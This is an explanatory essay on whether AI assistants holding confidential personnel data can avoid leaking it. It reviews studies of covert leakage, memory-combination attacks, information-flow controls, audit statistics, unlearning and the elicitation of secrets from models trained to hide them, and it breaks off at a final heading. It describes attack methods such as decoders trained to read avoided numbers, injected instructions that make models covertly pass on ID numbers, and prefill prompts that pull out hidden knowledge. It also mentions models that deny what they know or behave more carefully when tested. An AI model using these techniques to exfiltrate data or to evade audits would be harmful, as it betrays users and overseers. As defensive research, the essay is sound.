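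A simplified case shows how avoiding a number can reveal it. Suppose a model picks evenly from all two-digit numbers except the secret, 42, which it never writes. Any one list of 20 leaves out about four fifths of all numbers, so the absence of 42 reveals almost nothing. After 25 lists, any other number has only a 0.7% chance of never having appeared. On average, fewer than one other number is still missing, so the secret is easy to identify. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so the attacker first has to learn each model's usual pattern.

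At the firm, the manager could repeatedly ask for sample payrolls with made-up salaries. A discreet model told never to reveal 84,000 might use every plausible figure across the samples except that one.

### Does avoidance explain the leak?

Fairoze and colleagues tested the explanation by putting other numbers of the same length in the context alongside the protected one. The decoder never recovered these other numbers more often than chance, but in the models that leaked, it recovered the protected number far more often. The leak therefore comes from the duty to protect the number, not merely from its presence in the context.

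Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models (1 would mean the same order on both measures). Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Opus but leaked less, so avoidance can't fully explain the leaks.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference for some models. The table shows the share of digits that a decoder got right when the secrets had two digits. Random guessing would score 0.1.

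| How the instruction presents the secret | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal confidentiality policy | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.683 |
| Strict rule, with the secret at the end | 0.467 | 0.491 | 0.712 |
| Standard instruction | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.703 |
| "Keep it private" | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.695 |
| One line in a confidential memory file | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.656 |

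Opus's score rose from 0.054 with a one-line request to 0.643 with a long policy. Gemini avoided its secret almost completely under every wording, so added emphasis made little difference. With Opus or GPT-5.4, a security officer who reacted to a leak in the natural way, by writing a sterner instruction, could have made the leak worse.

The low figures deserve some caution because the researchers trained the decoder only on the standard instruction, and an attacker who trained one on the casual wording might do better. Each figure also rests on only ten secrets. And a casual instruction could make a model more likely to answer direct questions, which this comparison didn't measure. It would be rash for the firm to rely on a casual instruction to protect its salaries.

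### Limits of the number tests

The headline figures are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues report the request and decoder that worked best for each model. Those requests nearly always asked for long lists of numbers. Recipes, quizzes and creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. The attacker also has to know the secret's length, and the instruction has to name a particular value to protect, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no specific number to avoid.

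The numbers were random, whereas real salaries cluster around round figures, which could make them easier or harder to recover. All the two-digit secrets in the test had also appeared in the training data. This is realistic, since an attacker can easily try all 100 possibilities, but it means the decoder only had to recognise a familiar pattern. The four-digit result doesn't have this weakness, because the training and test numbers hardly overlapped.

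In one of two further experiments closer to ordinary use, the researchers gave models a single secret digit and had them answer 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots. Even after the researchers deleted every digit from the replies, a decoder identified Opus's secret 61% of the time and GPT-5.4's 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With GPT-5.4, the clue was the length of the reply. So unremarkable text can leak a secret, at least one as small as a single digit.

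The other experiment used personal memories, which are closer to a personnel record. Opus wrote routine messages with a selection of facts about one invented user in its context, and the attacker had to decide whether a given fact was among them. One email explaining changes in productivity didn't mention that the user had read two books on adoption, but the attacker correctly inferred that this fact was in the context. The attacker detected 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't. When Fairoze and colleagues lowered its false-alarm rate to 2.4%, the same as an ordinary judge's, it detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with the judge's 8%.

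Based on those figures, the risk seems real but modest. If the manager initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model held a note about the employee's post, a positive result from the cautious attacker would raise it to about 24%. That calculation assumes the attack works as well on personnel notes as on this one user's memories, which nobody has tested.

An attacker who can also inject instructions does much better. Fairoze and colleagues got both Opus and Gemini to covertly pass on whole nine-digit identity numbers, which neither model would give when simply asked.

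All eight models have newer successors, and there seem to be no published repeats of the story or number test on them. The limited evidence suggests that leakage may increase as models improve. Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models with 3 or 8 billion weights, but readers picked the right story 84% of the time for the 70-billion-weight model. Fairoze and colleagues followed one open model through its training and found that the remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits to 1.37. A larger or better-trained model picks up more from its instructions, including what to avoid. But these few models are a weak basis for predicting how current ones behave, and developers might be able to train models not to leak in this way.

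### Can a model safely know and not tell?

The claim still looks reasonable for a long, unusual secret and a casual reader, since none of these experiments recovered a paragraph of medical history from unrelated text. The claim is much weaker for secrets with only a few possible values, which are common in personnel records. Whether a job is at risk, for example, has only two possible answers. A salary under 100,000, rounded to the nearest thousand, is a two-digit number, the same size as the secrets that a decoder read perfectly from two models.

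The manager would still need a motive, many replies and a decoder trained on the same model. But querying Opus for the two-digit attack cost Fairoze and colleagues only about $134, and the same decoder works against every company that uses the model. The queries used to train the decoder go to the public model, so the firm would see only an employee's requests for sample payrolls.

A perfect record of refusals is therefore not enough to support the claim. The model would also have to write the same things whatever the secret was, a property called noninterference. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train for this when the secret has only a few possible values, all known in advance, by making a protected number appear exactly as often as any other. They don't know how to do it for secrets expressed in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the facts that the text must not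 depend on.

Software outside the model helps only if it ignores the wording of a reply. Once the model has read the leave record, FIDES treats even "Good morning" as derived from it. That looks more sensible if the length of a reply can encode a digit than it did when the only worry was a stated secret. The checker in FlowSeal reads a message and releases it if it finds no protected information, so it would probably pass a sample payroll that omits 84,000. Fixed formats work better because a yes, a date or a row in a rota leaves the model little room to vary.

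The firm can also keep the record out of sessions used for open-ended writing. If the manager wants a speech for the employee's return, a session that holds only the employee's name, job and the date can write it. That session doesn't have the employee's salary or diagnosis, so it can't leak them in its reasoning or in the speech.

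## What ignorance costs, and what filtered pieces reveal together

An assistant given only a name, a job and a return date can write a welcome-back speech, but most of the manager's requests need more information. One objection to knowing less is therefore that it makes the assistant useless. Another is that it fails to protect secrets, because people can work them out by combining facts that each looked harmless when the firm released them. Releasing more facts to make the assistant useful also gives people more to combine, so addressing the first objection strengthens the second.

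### A rota planned without the leave

Suppose every early shift in the warehouse needs someone with a forklift licence, and only two people on the team have one. One is the employee on medical leave until 14 March, and there are ten early shifts in March before that date. An assistant that has the names and licences but not the absences gives each driver five shifts. The plan looks fair and satisfies every rule in the assistant's instructions, but five shifts have no driver. The team's regular manager would probably spot the mistake, but a stand-in might not notice until the first uncovered shift starts.

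The line "unavailable until 14 March" would have fixed all five shifts. The firm can also protect itself with ordinary code that blocks shift planning unless the input includes a current absence list.

### How little a prompt can contain

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* measures how much private detail a model can do without. The researchers took 315 real chatbot requests and 218 medical and legal exam questions. Their software could keep each private detail, make it vaguer (turning Kochi into "a coastal city in South India") or remove it. It started with the most heavily stripped prompt and put details back one step at a time, trying the least revealing versions first, until the model's answer was as good as its answer to the full prompt. For the chatbot requests, software put the real values back into the answers before GPT-4o judged them.

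The table shows what the search did with the private details in the chatbot requests.

| Model | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Stronger models generally needed fewer details left unchanged, though there were exceptions. All of these models are now old, so newer ones can probably manage with even fewer. On the exam questions, GPT-5 needed only 1.1% of the details unchanged, but that figure makes the method look better than it is, because the test used only questions that the models could already answer five times in a row, and the models may have seen some of them in training.

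The firm can't run this search on every request, because the search needs the answer to the full prompt for comparison. It also can't rely on a model to choose what to remove, because models that had to choose in one go tended to blur details they could have removed, and so shared too much. Removing every detail often made the task fail. The firm could instead run the search in advance on typical jobs, such as a shift plan, and turn the results into filter rules.

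Which facts a model gets seems to matter more than how many. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, gave models long histories of invented users and asked which of four replies suited the user best. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.7% without any history (guessing would give 25%) and 54.4% with all of it. It got the same score with only the 5% of the text that a simple search ranked most relevant. With only the passage that mattered, about 1% of the text, it scored 70.0%, so the rest of the history was lowering its score.

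That search found the important passage for only 61% of the questions. It did especially badly when a user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it, because it could find the preference but miss the request. A filter at the firm could make the same mistake by passing on the original date of return from leave but not the letter that extended the leave.

When a fact must be withheld, removing it is often safer than inventing a substitute. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, removed or replaced single facts in 384 prompts and had another model score the answers. When the user wanted a concrete task done, removing a health fact made almost no difference, but inventing a different one led to scores 14 points lower than removing it. The model treated the invented fact as true and solved the wrong problem.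 For a rota, "unavailable" is therefore better than a made-up holiday. In personal conversations, where the model mainly needed something to respond to, inventing a health fact worked slightly better than removing it.

### Secrets that no single session contains

*Operationalizing Data Minimization* also tested whether other models could guess the hidden details. They recovered at most 15% of the details that had been made vaguer and 8% of those that had been removed. But each model saw only one prompt, whereas an assistant with memory collects facts for months.

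*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called MemJoin, with 288 invented cases, each made up of four or five earlier sessions and a later everyday request. In one case, the first session describes "Wickerway Circuit" as a schedule for repaying rent arrears at a certain neighbourhood centre. In the second, the user's next payment date is said to follow a particular sequence. The third connects that sequence to Wickerway Circuit, and the fourth gives the date. The user later asks for a message to the letting office about changing a payment date, and the message doesn't need to mention the arrears schedule. Other cases involve explaining leave to a manager or colleague.

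Three models checked every case. For a case to pass, none of them could find the secret in any single session, at least two had to find it in the whole history, and none could find it once the researchers broke a connecting reference.

Six memory systems then turned the sessions into notes and gave the answering model up to five of those notes. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. It answered each request three times, and a case counted as a disclosure only if at least two answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

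| What the model received | Cases disclosed | Answers declining all or part | Helpfulness (0 to 3) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 53.1% | 0.94 | 12.8% |
| Retrieved memory (range for six systems) | 5.9–13.9% | 5.6–10.0% | 1.68–1.82 | 13.5–20.1% |
| Full history | 22.9% | 3.9% | 1.83 | 18.1% |

The results support both objections. Without history, the model leaked nothing but was about half as helpful, and with memory, it sometimes stated a secret that nobody had told it outright.

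How much ignorance hurts performance is less clear than the refusals suggest. By the stricter measure of completed tasks, the model did only slightly worse without history, partly because it completed so few tasks under any condition. Refusal rates also vary by model. A follow-up tested Qwen2.5-7B on the 204 tasks that tested content alone. Without history, it declined only 9.3% of the time and scored 1.43 for helpfulness, compared with 1.58 to 1.76 with retrieved memory. Much of the 53.1% therefore seems to come from one model's tendency to refuse when it could have written a draft with gaps. A model with no history also lacks facts the task needs, which a good filter would supply.

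That model was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small by current standards, with its reasoning switched off. The researchers reran the test with seven models of 3 to 31 billion weights, some with reasoning on, and disclosure from retrieved memory ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. They didn't use a leading commercial model to answer. Such a model might follow the privacy instruction better, but it might also be better at combining the clues.

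### Cutting the links and leaving the facts

Two of the memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT, gave the model the service, the place and the date every time, yet they led to fewer disclosures than the full history did. Yang, Yang and colleagues suspected that the connections between notes mattered as well as the contents. To test this, they used software to give names and reference codes that appeared in several notes a different label in each clause. They then compared the 207 cases in which all three details stayed visible.

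Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. With the original history, presented message by message, it fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. A scanner for sensitive words would have found the same words before and after the change, so it would have missed the difference.

The next table compares this with other remedies across the whole test. "Content tasks" are the 204 tasks that required specific content.

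| Remedy | Disclosed, A-Mem | Disclosed, MemGPT | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 11.1% | |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 5.9% | Refusals fell with A-Mem and nearly doubled with MemGPT |
| Mask personal values | 0% | 0% | Completed at most 3.9% of content tasks, from 15.7–18.1% |
| Keep only the top note | 0% | 0% | Completed at most 9.3% of content tasks |
| Relabel shared names and codes | 5.6% | 1.4% | Refusals on content tasks nearly doubled |
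| Filter the finished answer | 0% | 0.3% | Completed 12.0% of content tasks, from 13.6% (average of six systems) |

The output filter did best. Across all six memory systems, it cut the number of answers that stated the whole secret from 546 to 5. But unlike the answering model, it ran on GPT-5.6-terra, a much stronger model, and received a list of the kinds of information each task needed and the kinds it ruled out. Someone at the firm would have to write such a list for each type of request. The filter could only delete words or refuse, but it still relied on a model's judgement.

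Training also reduced disclosure. With retrieved memory and the same prompt, a Qwen model trained with Lan's contextual-integrity method disclosed the secret in at most 1.0% of cases, compared with 1.0% to 2.1% for the untrained model. But the trained model also completed fewer content tasks, between 2.5% and 5.9%, compared with 7.4% to 11.3%.

### Two permitted facts about one absence

The manager is allowed to see the team's budget, which lists a temporary worker covering the employee's shifts until 14 March under cost code 7410. Everyone at the firm is allowed to read the finance guide, which defines code 7410 as cover during medical leave. The manager can therefore combine the two documents to learn that the employee is on medical leave, although neither states it.

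If the manager asks why the team is over budget, the assistant may well explain, even without access to the personnel record, that the employee's medical leave has been expensive. Governments handle such cases with a rule called classification by compilation, under which harmless facts can become secret when combined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that giving each tool the narrowest possible access doesn't stop an agent from combining what the tools return.

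The firm could charge all temporary cover to one code, whatever the reason for the absence. Like the relabelling in MemJoin, this removes the link but still lets the manager see the cost and the dates, though somebody has to notice the link first.

Database researchers have worked on automating this under the name controlled query evaluation. A program called a censor decides which answers a user gets, and it has to ensure that no set of them implies the secret, however many questions the user asks. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) writes the condition as

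*O* ∪ Th ⊭ *P*(*a*)

where *O* is a set of general rules about the subject, Th is everything the user can learn from the censor's answers, and *P*(*a*) is the protected fact. The symbol ⊭ means "does not imply". An optimal censor also withholds no more than it has to.

In the budget case, a censor needs to hide only the cost code or the entry in the finance guide, and the choice between them is arbitrary. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids the choice by releasing only the answers that every optimal censor would release. Here that means hiding both, even though the manager could safely have seen one of them.

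A censor also can't account for facts that nobody has written down. If a colleague has seen the employee on crutches, the manager may need only one of the two documents, or neither. Language models make outside facts like these easier to use. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), AI agents searched the web for the people behind Hacker News and Reddit profiles and identified 25% to 67% of them. Of those identifications, 70% to 90% were right. The agents took minutes to do work that could take a human investigator hours. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an agent that identified someone from a ChatGPT conversation with the names removed, using small clues spread over several messages. The firm therefore can't assume that a combination will stay secret just because it is tedious to work out.

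Outsiders can also combine what the assistant itself sends out. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) found that research agents often revealed private company information through their web searches, and that training them only to do the task well made this worse. If the director's assistant looks up redundancy terms and then the market rate for the employee's job, the two searches together reveal more than either alone.

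A model without the record may also guess. Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* and found that redaction removes what users say about themselves, but not what a model assumes about them. The model then exposes the people who fit its assumptions and misdescribes the rest. If the assistant sees a long absence and writes "parental leave" in the team calendar, it has leaked nothing from the record, but the employee may still have to answer awkward questions.

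### A danger that no compartment shows

Facts in different compartments can also reveal a danger when combined. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested groups of AI agents on 65 problems in which each agent held some facts that the others lacked. In one problem, four agents had to choose where to evacuate people. One agent knew that the water was just below the bridge, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. The group needed both facts to rule out the bridge.

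Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents were free to share everything, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew and rarely asked what the others might know. Groups of people had similar trouble on three of the problems, scoring 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. Simple rules for the conversation substantially improved the agents' results. The researchers had chosen problems that agents couldn't solve without sharing, so ordinary work would show a smaller gap. But compartments would also forbid some of the sharing that these agents failed to do.

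Suppose a second forklift driver at the firm starts taking a medicine that causes drowsiness. The personnel file mentions the medicine but not the rota. The manager's assistant sees a licensed driver and assigns night shifts on the forklift. A model with access to both the personnel file and the rota could notice the danger.

A model that knows a user's background might still not act on it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied conversations donated by users in four countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies twice, first without any background and then with the health facts that the user had mentioned in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that looked safe at first were high-risk for that particular user. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since an exercise that suits most people can harm someone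 recovering from surgery. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which supplied the rating scale, describes similar cases in which advice rated 5 out of 7 for a generic user fell to 2 or 3.

In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read, the user had usually mentioned the relevant fact, sometimes in the same conversation. ChatGPT used such facts to adjust its tone and content but gave no extra warning. A model, not doctors, made the ratings, and ChatGPT may not have had access to every earlier conversation. Even so, the results suggest that giving a model all the facts doesn't ensure it will identify a danger or warn the user.

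A warning also discloses something, because the manager can't rearrange the shifts without learning that the driver can't use the forklift. This is true whether the warning comes from a discreet model or from a note, "no driving until 1 April", that the personnel office adds to the planning model's data. Such notes work only for dangers that someone has foreseen. To catch the others, the firm could have a separate session read both the personnel files and the finished rota and report any problem to the director, without ever communicating with the manager.

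### Does a discreet model handle inference better?

A model that knows about the medical leave can recognise that the budget line and the finance guide together reveal it. Without that knowledge, it would have no reason to be careful with either. This is probably the best argument for discretion when facts can be combined, and *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) partially tests it.

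The researchers divided data among several agents so that no single agent's table revealed a secret. They then gave an attacker a correct plan to follow as it questioned the agents one after another, so the results are close to a worst case. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of secrets the agents protected and the second is the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

| What each agent had to go on | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
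|---|---|---|---|
| Its own table | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and the past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner already knew | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| The list and a shared log of questions and answers, with a veto for every agent | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

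Compartments alone protected secrets poorly with the two weaker models. The shared log raised protection to nearly 90% without reducing the share of harmless requests that succeeded. GPT-5 did slightly better without the log, as long as it had the list and the past questions.

All the successful defences used the list of sensitive combinations, which somebody had to write. A firm with such a list could also use ordinary code to block the finance guide in any session that had already opened the budget. Discretion has a clear advantage only for combinations that nobody has listed, and there the evidence isn't encouraging. In MemJoin, the model that received everything had an instruction to be discreet but no list, and it stated the secret more often than the same model did with any of the six memory systems.

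## What can be proved or tested in each design

Suppose the employee hears about the restructuring and asks the firm to show that its assistant can't reveal to the manager which employees' posts are at risk. If the firm keeps data away from the model, an outside auditor hired by the firm can inspect what the model received. If software outside the model controls what information leaves, the auditor can check a proof about that software. If the firm relies on the model's discretion, the auditor can only run tests.

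### What an input log can prove

With filtered input, the auditor asks for a log of everything that the manager's sessions received, including instructions, retrieved passages, saved notes and tool results. Write *S* for the secret, *X* for the model's input and *Y* for its output. A basic result of information theory is that

I(*S*; *Y*) ≤ I(*S*; *X*)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the input reveals nothing about the post, the output can't either, whatever the manager asks. The auditor doesn't need to understand the model.

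This assumes that the weights hold nothing about the post and that the log is complete. The log therefore has to be written by software that the model can't alter, at the point where text enters the model.

A log also shows only what the model received, not what it would have received if the post had been safe. If the filter left the employee off a list of possible trainers because of the note, the list alone would not reveal the reason. The auditor can change the note in a copy of the record, run the filter again and compare the two inputs character by character. If the filter is ordinary code, one comparison shows whether the note affected the input for that request. A language model used as a filter may choose differently each time, so the auditor can only sample its behaviour.

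*Mirage* (2026) deals with a leak that doesn't appear in an input log. Software that runs a model may keep its calculations for text it has recently processed, so that another request with the same opening gets a faster reply. If the director and the manager share this store, the manager can test guesses about what the director wrote by timing the replies. The defence in *Mirage* evens out these delays, but its guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the delay before the first word follows nearly the same pattern whether the guess is right or wrong. The firm could instead give each user a separate store.

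### What a proof about the software leaves out

When label checks protect the record, the model may read all of it, and the auditor needs a proof that the code never sends labelled data to anyone who isn't on the list of permitted recipients. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that such guarantees often fail where label tracking stops, and gives two examples from CaMeL.

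CaMeL can leak a secret through code that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets a public marker to "safe" and changes it only if the post is at risk. If the post is safe, the change never runs, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret, and the manager can read it. Blocked attempts can also leak information, because whether CaMeL blocks a program can reveal one bit about a secret. An ordinary loop outside the tracked code lets the program try again, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole salary.

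Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved, with the proof checker Lean, that data in it follows its labels. The proof covers the actual program that calls the model, not just its design, but it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. In 1,296 attacked runs on simulated banking tasks, two attacks succeeded, so a machine-checked proof about labels doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

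*PACE* (2026) sets a stricter condition for code that handles a secret. The code must produce the same result whatever the secret's value, and the result includes whether an action occurs, whether the code finishes and what metadata it exposes. The auditor should also include timing and length, because the length of a reply alone revealed a digit in one experiment by Fairoze and colleagues.

The proof also assumes that the labels, the identities and the policy are correct. If a clerk mistakenly lists the manager as a reader of the restructuring papers, the code will deliver the papers to the manager and the proof will still be valid. *SPA* adds that where each tool has its own policy, the guarantee depends on all of those policies being correct and complete. Somebody has to keep checking the labels, even though the auditor can check the proof just once for each version of the software.

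### What 300 clean tests are worth

Nobody can yet read a model's weights and work out everything it might write, so for discretion the auditor has to count leaks in test conversations. If the model leaks in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model leaks with probability *p* = 1% on each independent test, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* = 300 tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 4.9%. Seeing none in 300 tests thus rules out leak rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the minimum number of tests as 299. The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three and use for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered.

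The true rate could be far below 1%, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If a payroll company offers the assistant to many firms and the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 leaks a day. The company would need 30,000 clean tests to lower the limit to one leak a day, and about 11 million to lower it to one leak a year.

In the trial by Deep and colleagues, an output filter stopped all 15,000 attacks, which would put an upper limit of 0.02% on its leak rate, or two leaks a day at the same volume. The limit doesn't strictly apply, because the attacker learned from earlier replies and so the attacks weren't independent. The trial counted only exact copies of the secret, and for those the auditor can get better evidence by reading the filter's code and checking that every reply passes through it.

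Kaur shows that a few good tests can provide more evidence than many weak ones. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of leaky models and 10% of sound ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is leaky fall ninefold. If it instead succeeded against 90% of both kinds, a failure would not change the odds. Routine questions are much weaker tests. If each one draws a leak from a leaky model once in a thousand tries, and from a sound model half as often, the auditor would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds ninefold.

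The bound assumes that the tests are independent, but 300 rewordings of one question are not. If a model detects that it is being tested and responds more carefully, all 300 results may depend on that detection.

### Attackers who search, and attackers who wait

The test conversations also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 makes the model reveal the note every time. A random sample of 300 wordings has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who tries thousands of variations may find it and then use nothing else, which raises the leak rate for that attacker from almost zero to 100% without any change to the model. The auditor's result doesn't apply to this attacker because the auditor sampled from a different distribution of questions.

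*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method for predicting rare failures from a small test set. The method estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to a much larger number of questions. This could help the payroll company with ordinary users, but it too relies on future questions being like past ones.

An attacker can defeat a test without searching. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers someone who can interfere with what a system reads but does nothing until it has passed its test. At the firm, this might be an employee who edits shared documents. During the test the system behaves exactly as it would without the attacker, so no analysis of the results can tell the two apart. Afterwards, the expected number of extra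 failures is at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

where *H* is the number of unmonitored conversations, *v* and *p* are the failure rates with and without interference, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an unattacked system passes. With 1,000 conversations, rates of 21% and 1%, and a 95% chance of passing, that comes to 190 extra leaks. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also fails more sound systems.

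In Singh's experiment with simulated banking tasks, an attack that began after certification caused about two extra security violations for every four tasks. Monitoring that continued after certification and could permanently withdraw permission cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though the agents also carried out fewer tasks. The firm should therefore treat a passed test as permission to start, and keep monitoring the agents afterward.

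### When the test looks in the wrong place

A clean result also depends on how well the human or automated judge detects leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If a judge catches only one leak in ten, the true leak rate after 300 clean tests could be as high as about 10%, compared with 1% if it caught every leak.

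Most judges look for the secret in the text. A search for the hidden word would have found nothing in any story from Holtzman and West's experiment, and an ordinary judge detected fewer personal memories than the attacker trained by Fairoze and colleagues did.

A model can leak a secret by whether it answers. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports that one model usually agreed to repeat a list of short strings but often refused if the list contained a piece of its secret. A second model did the same, but a third did not. A judge reading the refusals would have found nothing wrong with them.

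To avoid relying on a judge, the auditor can test for noninterference by running the same requests with the post safe and with the post at risk, then training a reader to tell the two sets of answers apart. If the reader succeeds on new answers, the model leaks. Failure doesn't prove that the model has no leak, because a better reader might succeed.

### Checking that the weights lack a fact

An input log covers only the context, so the auditor also has to ask what the model learned in training. The auditor may be able to tell from the dates. If the firm decided on the cuts in January and the provider finished training the model the previous autumn, the weights can't contain the decision, unless the provider or the firm has since trained the model on the firm's conversations or files.

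It is much harder to show that a model has lost a fact it once learned. Developers can change the weights to suppress chosen material, a process called unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tested the main methods and found that the models' activations still revealed which texts the models were supposed to have forgotten. Ordinary checks missed this because they covered only what the models wrote.

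Further training can bring back content that a model has unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that didn't include it, while models trained without the content from the start did not. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested withstood attacks of this kind.

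An unlearned model's relearning speed needs to be compared with that of a model that never learned the material. In one experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited model recovered a secret after a single training step, but that step trained it on the secret itself, which could teach the fact to a model that never knew it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) controls for this by giving the same further training to the unlearned model and to one that never saw the data. If the unlearned model recovers the material consistently faster, some of it was probably still there. If both learn at the same speed, the auditor has found no trace, but one may still exist.

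Training records give better evidence than tests of the finished model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-resistant record of a training run that a verifier can use to check whether the trainer used a given document. Even a verifier who has only the finished weights can detect undeclared data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys methods that would let a company prove facts about its training data without showing the data to the auditor. Methods for proving a whole training run this way are still prototypes.

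These records show which documents the model was trained on, but not which facts those documents contained. The firm could prove that it left out the personnel file and still have trained on an email that mentions the salary. Separate adapters reduce the search, since the auditor has to check only the documents used to train the manager's adapter.

### Models trained to keep a secret

How likely is an auditor to find a secret that a model is hiding? Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. They made three kinds:

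- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One follows an instruction that arrives in code with the user's question, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, and never reveals what the instruction says.
- One answers health and lifestyle questions as if it knows the user's gender, and denies knowing it.

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what sort of secret to look for. The table shows its success when the questions asked for the secret outright. For the coded instruction, the figure is a score out of 100 for the closest of five guesses. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time.

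| Secret | Conversation only | With the best view of the model's internals | With the best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Coded instruction | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| User's gender | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote the user's next message, starting from words such as "Yes, it's:". Models seem to learn secrecy as part of the assistant's role and drop it when they write as someone else. The method needs no access to the model's internals but more control than a chat window gives, so the auditor could use it and the manager probably couldn't.

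The secret word was hard to find partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the word internally. When the model instead gave hints in a conversation, the auditor found the word 42% of the time from the text alone and up to 85% of the time with access to the model's internals.

These models are small, and the researchers planted their secrets in a single round of training, which can make a secret unnaturally easy to read. In an earlier draft, the secret word looked much easier to find from the models' internals, before Cywiński and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training data.

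Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) later improved on some of these results in *Activation Oracles* by training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for earlier methods that used the model's internals. On the coded instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier methods, but this was still far below the prompting method.

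But a tool for reading a model's activations can learn not to report what they contain. For *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in that word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, one trained on a model with a different secret 71%, and one trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The word was still detectable inside the oracle that failed to name it.

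*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that nobody planted for an experiment. Several Chinese models give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently contain the correct information. The best elicitation methods produced many more true answers, including from large models, but none eliminated the false ones.

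A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a secret unless the method usually finds similar ones. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the model does or doesn't hold the note, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 7% of such secrets, a failed search lowers the probability that the model holds the note from 50% to 48%. If it finds 97%, the probability falls to 3%. To estimate the method's success rate, the auditor could plant an invented note of the same kind in a copy of the model and see how often the method finds it.

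### After a leak

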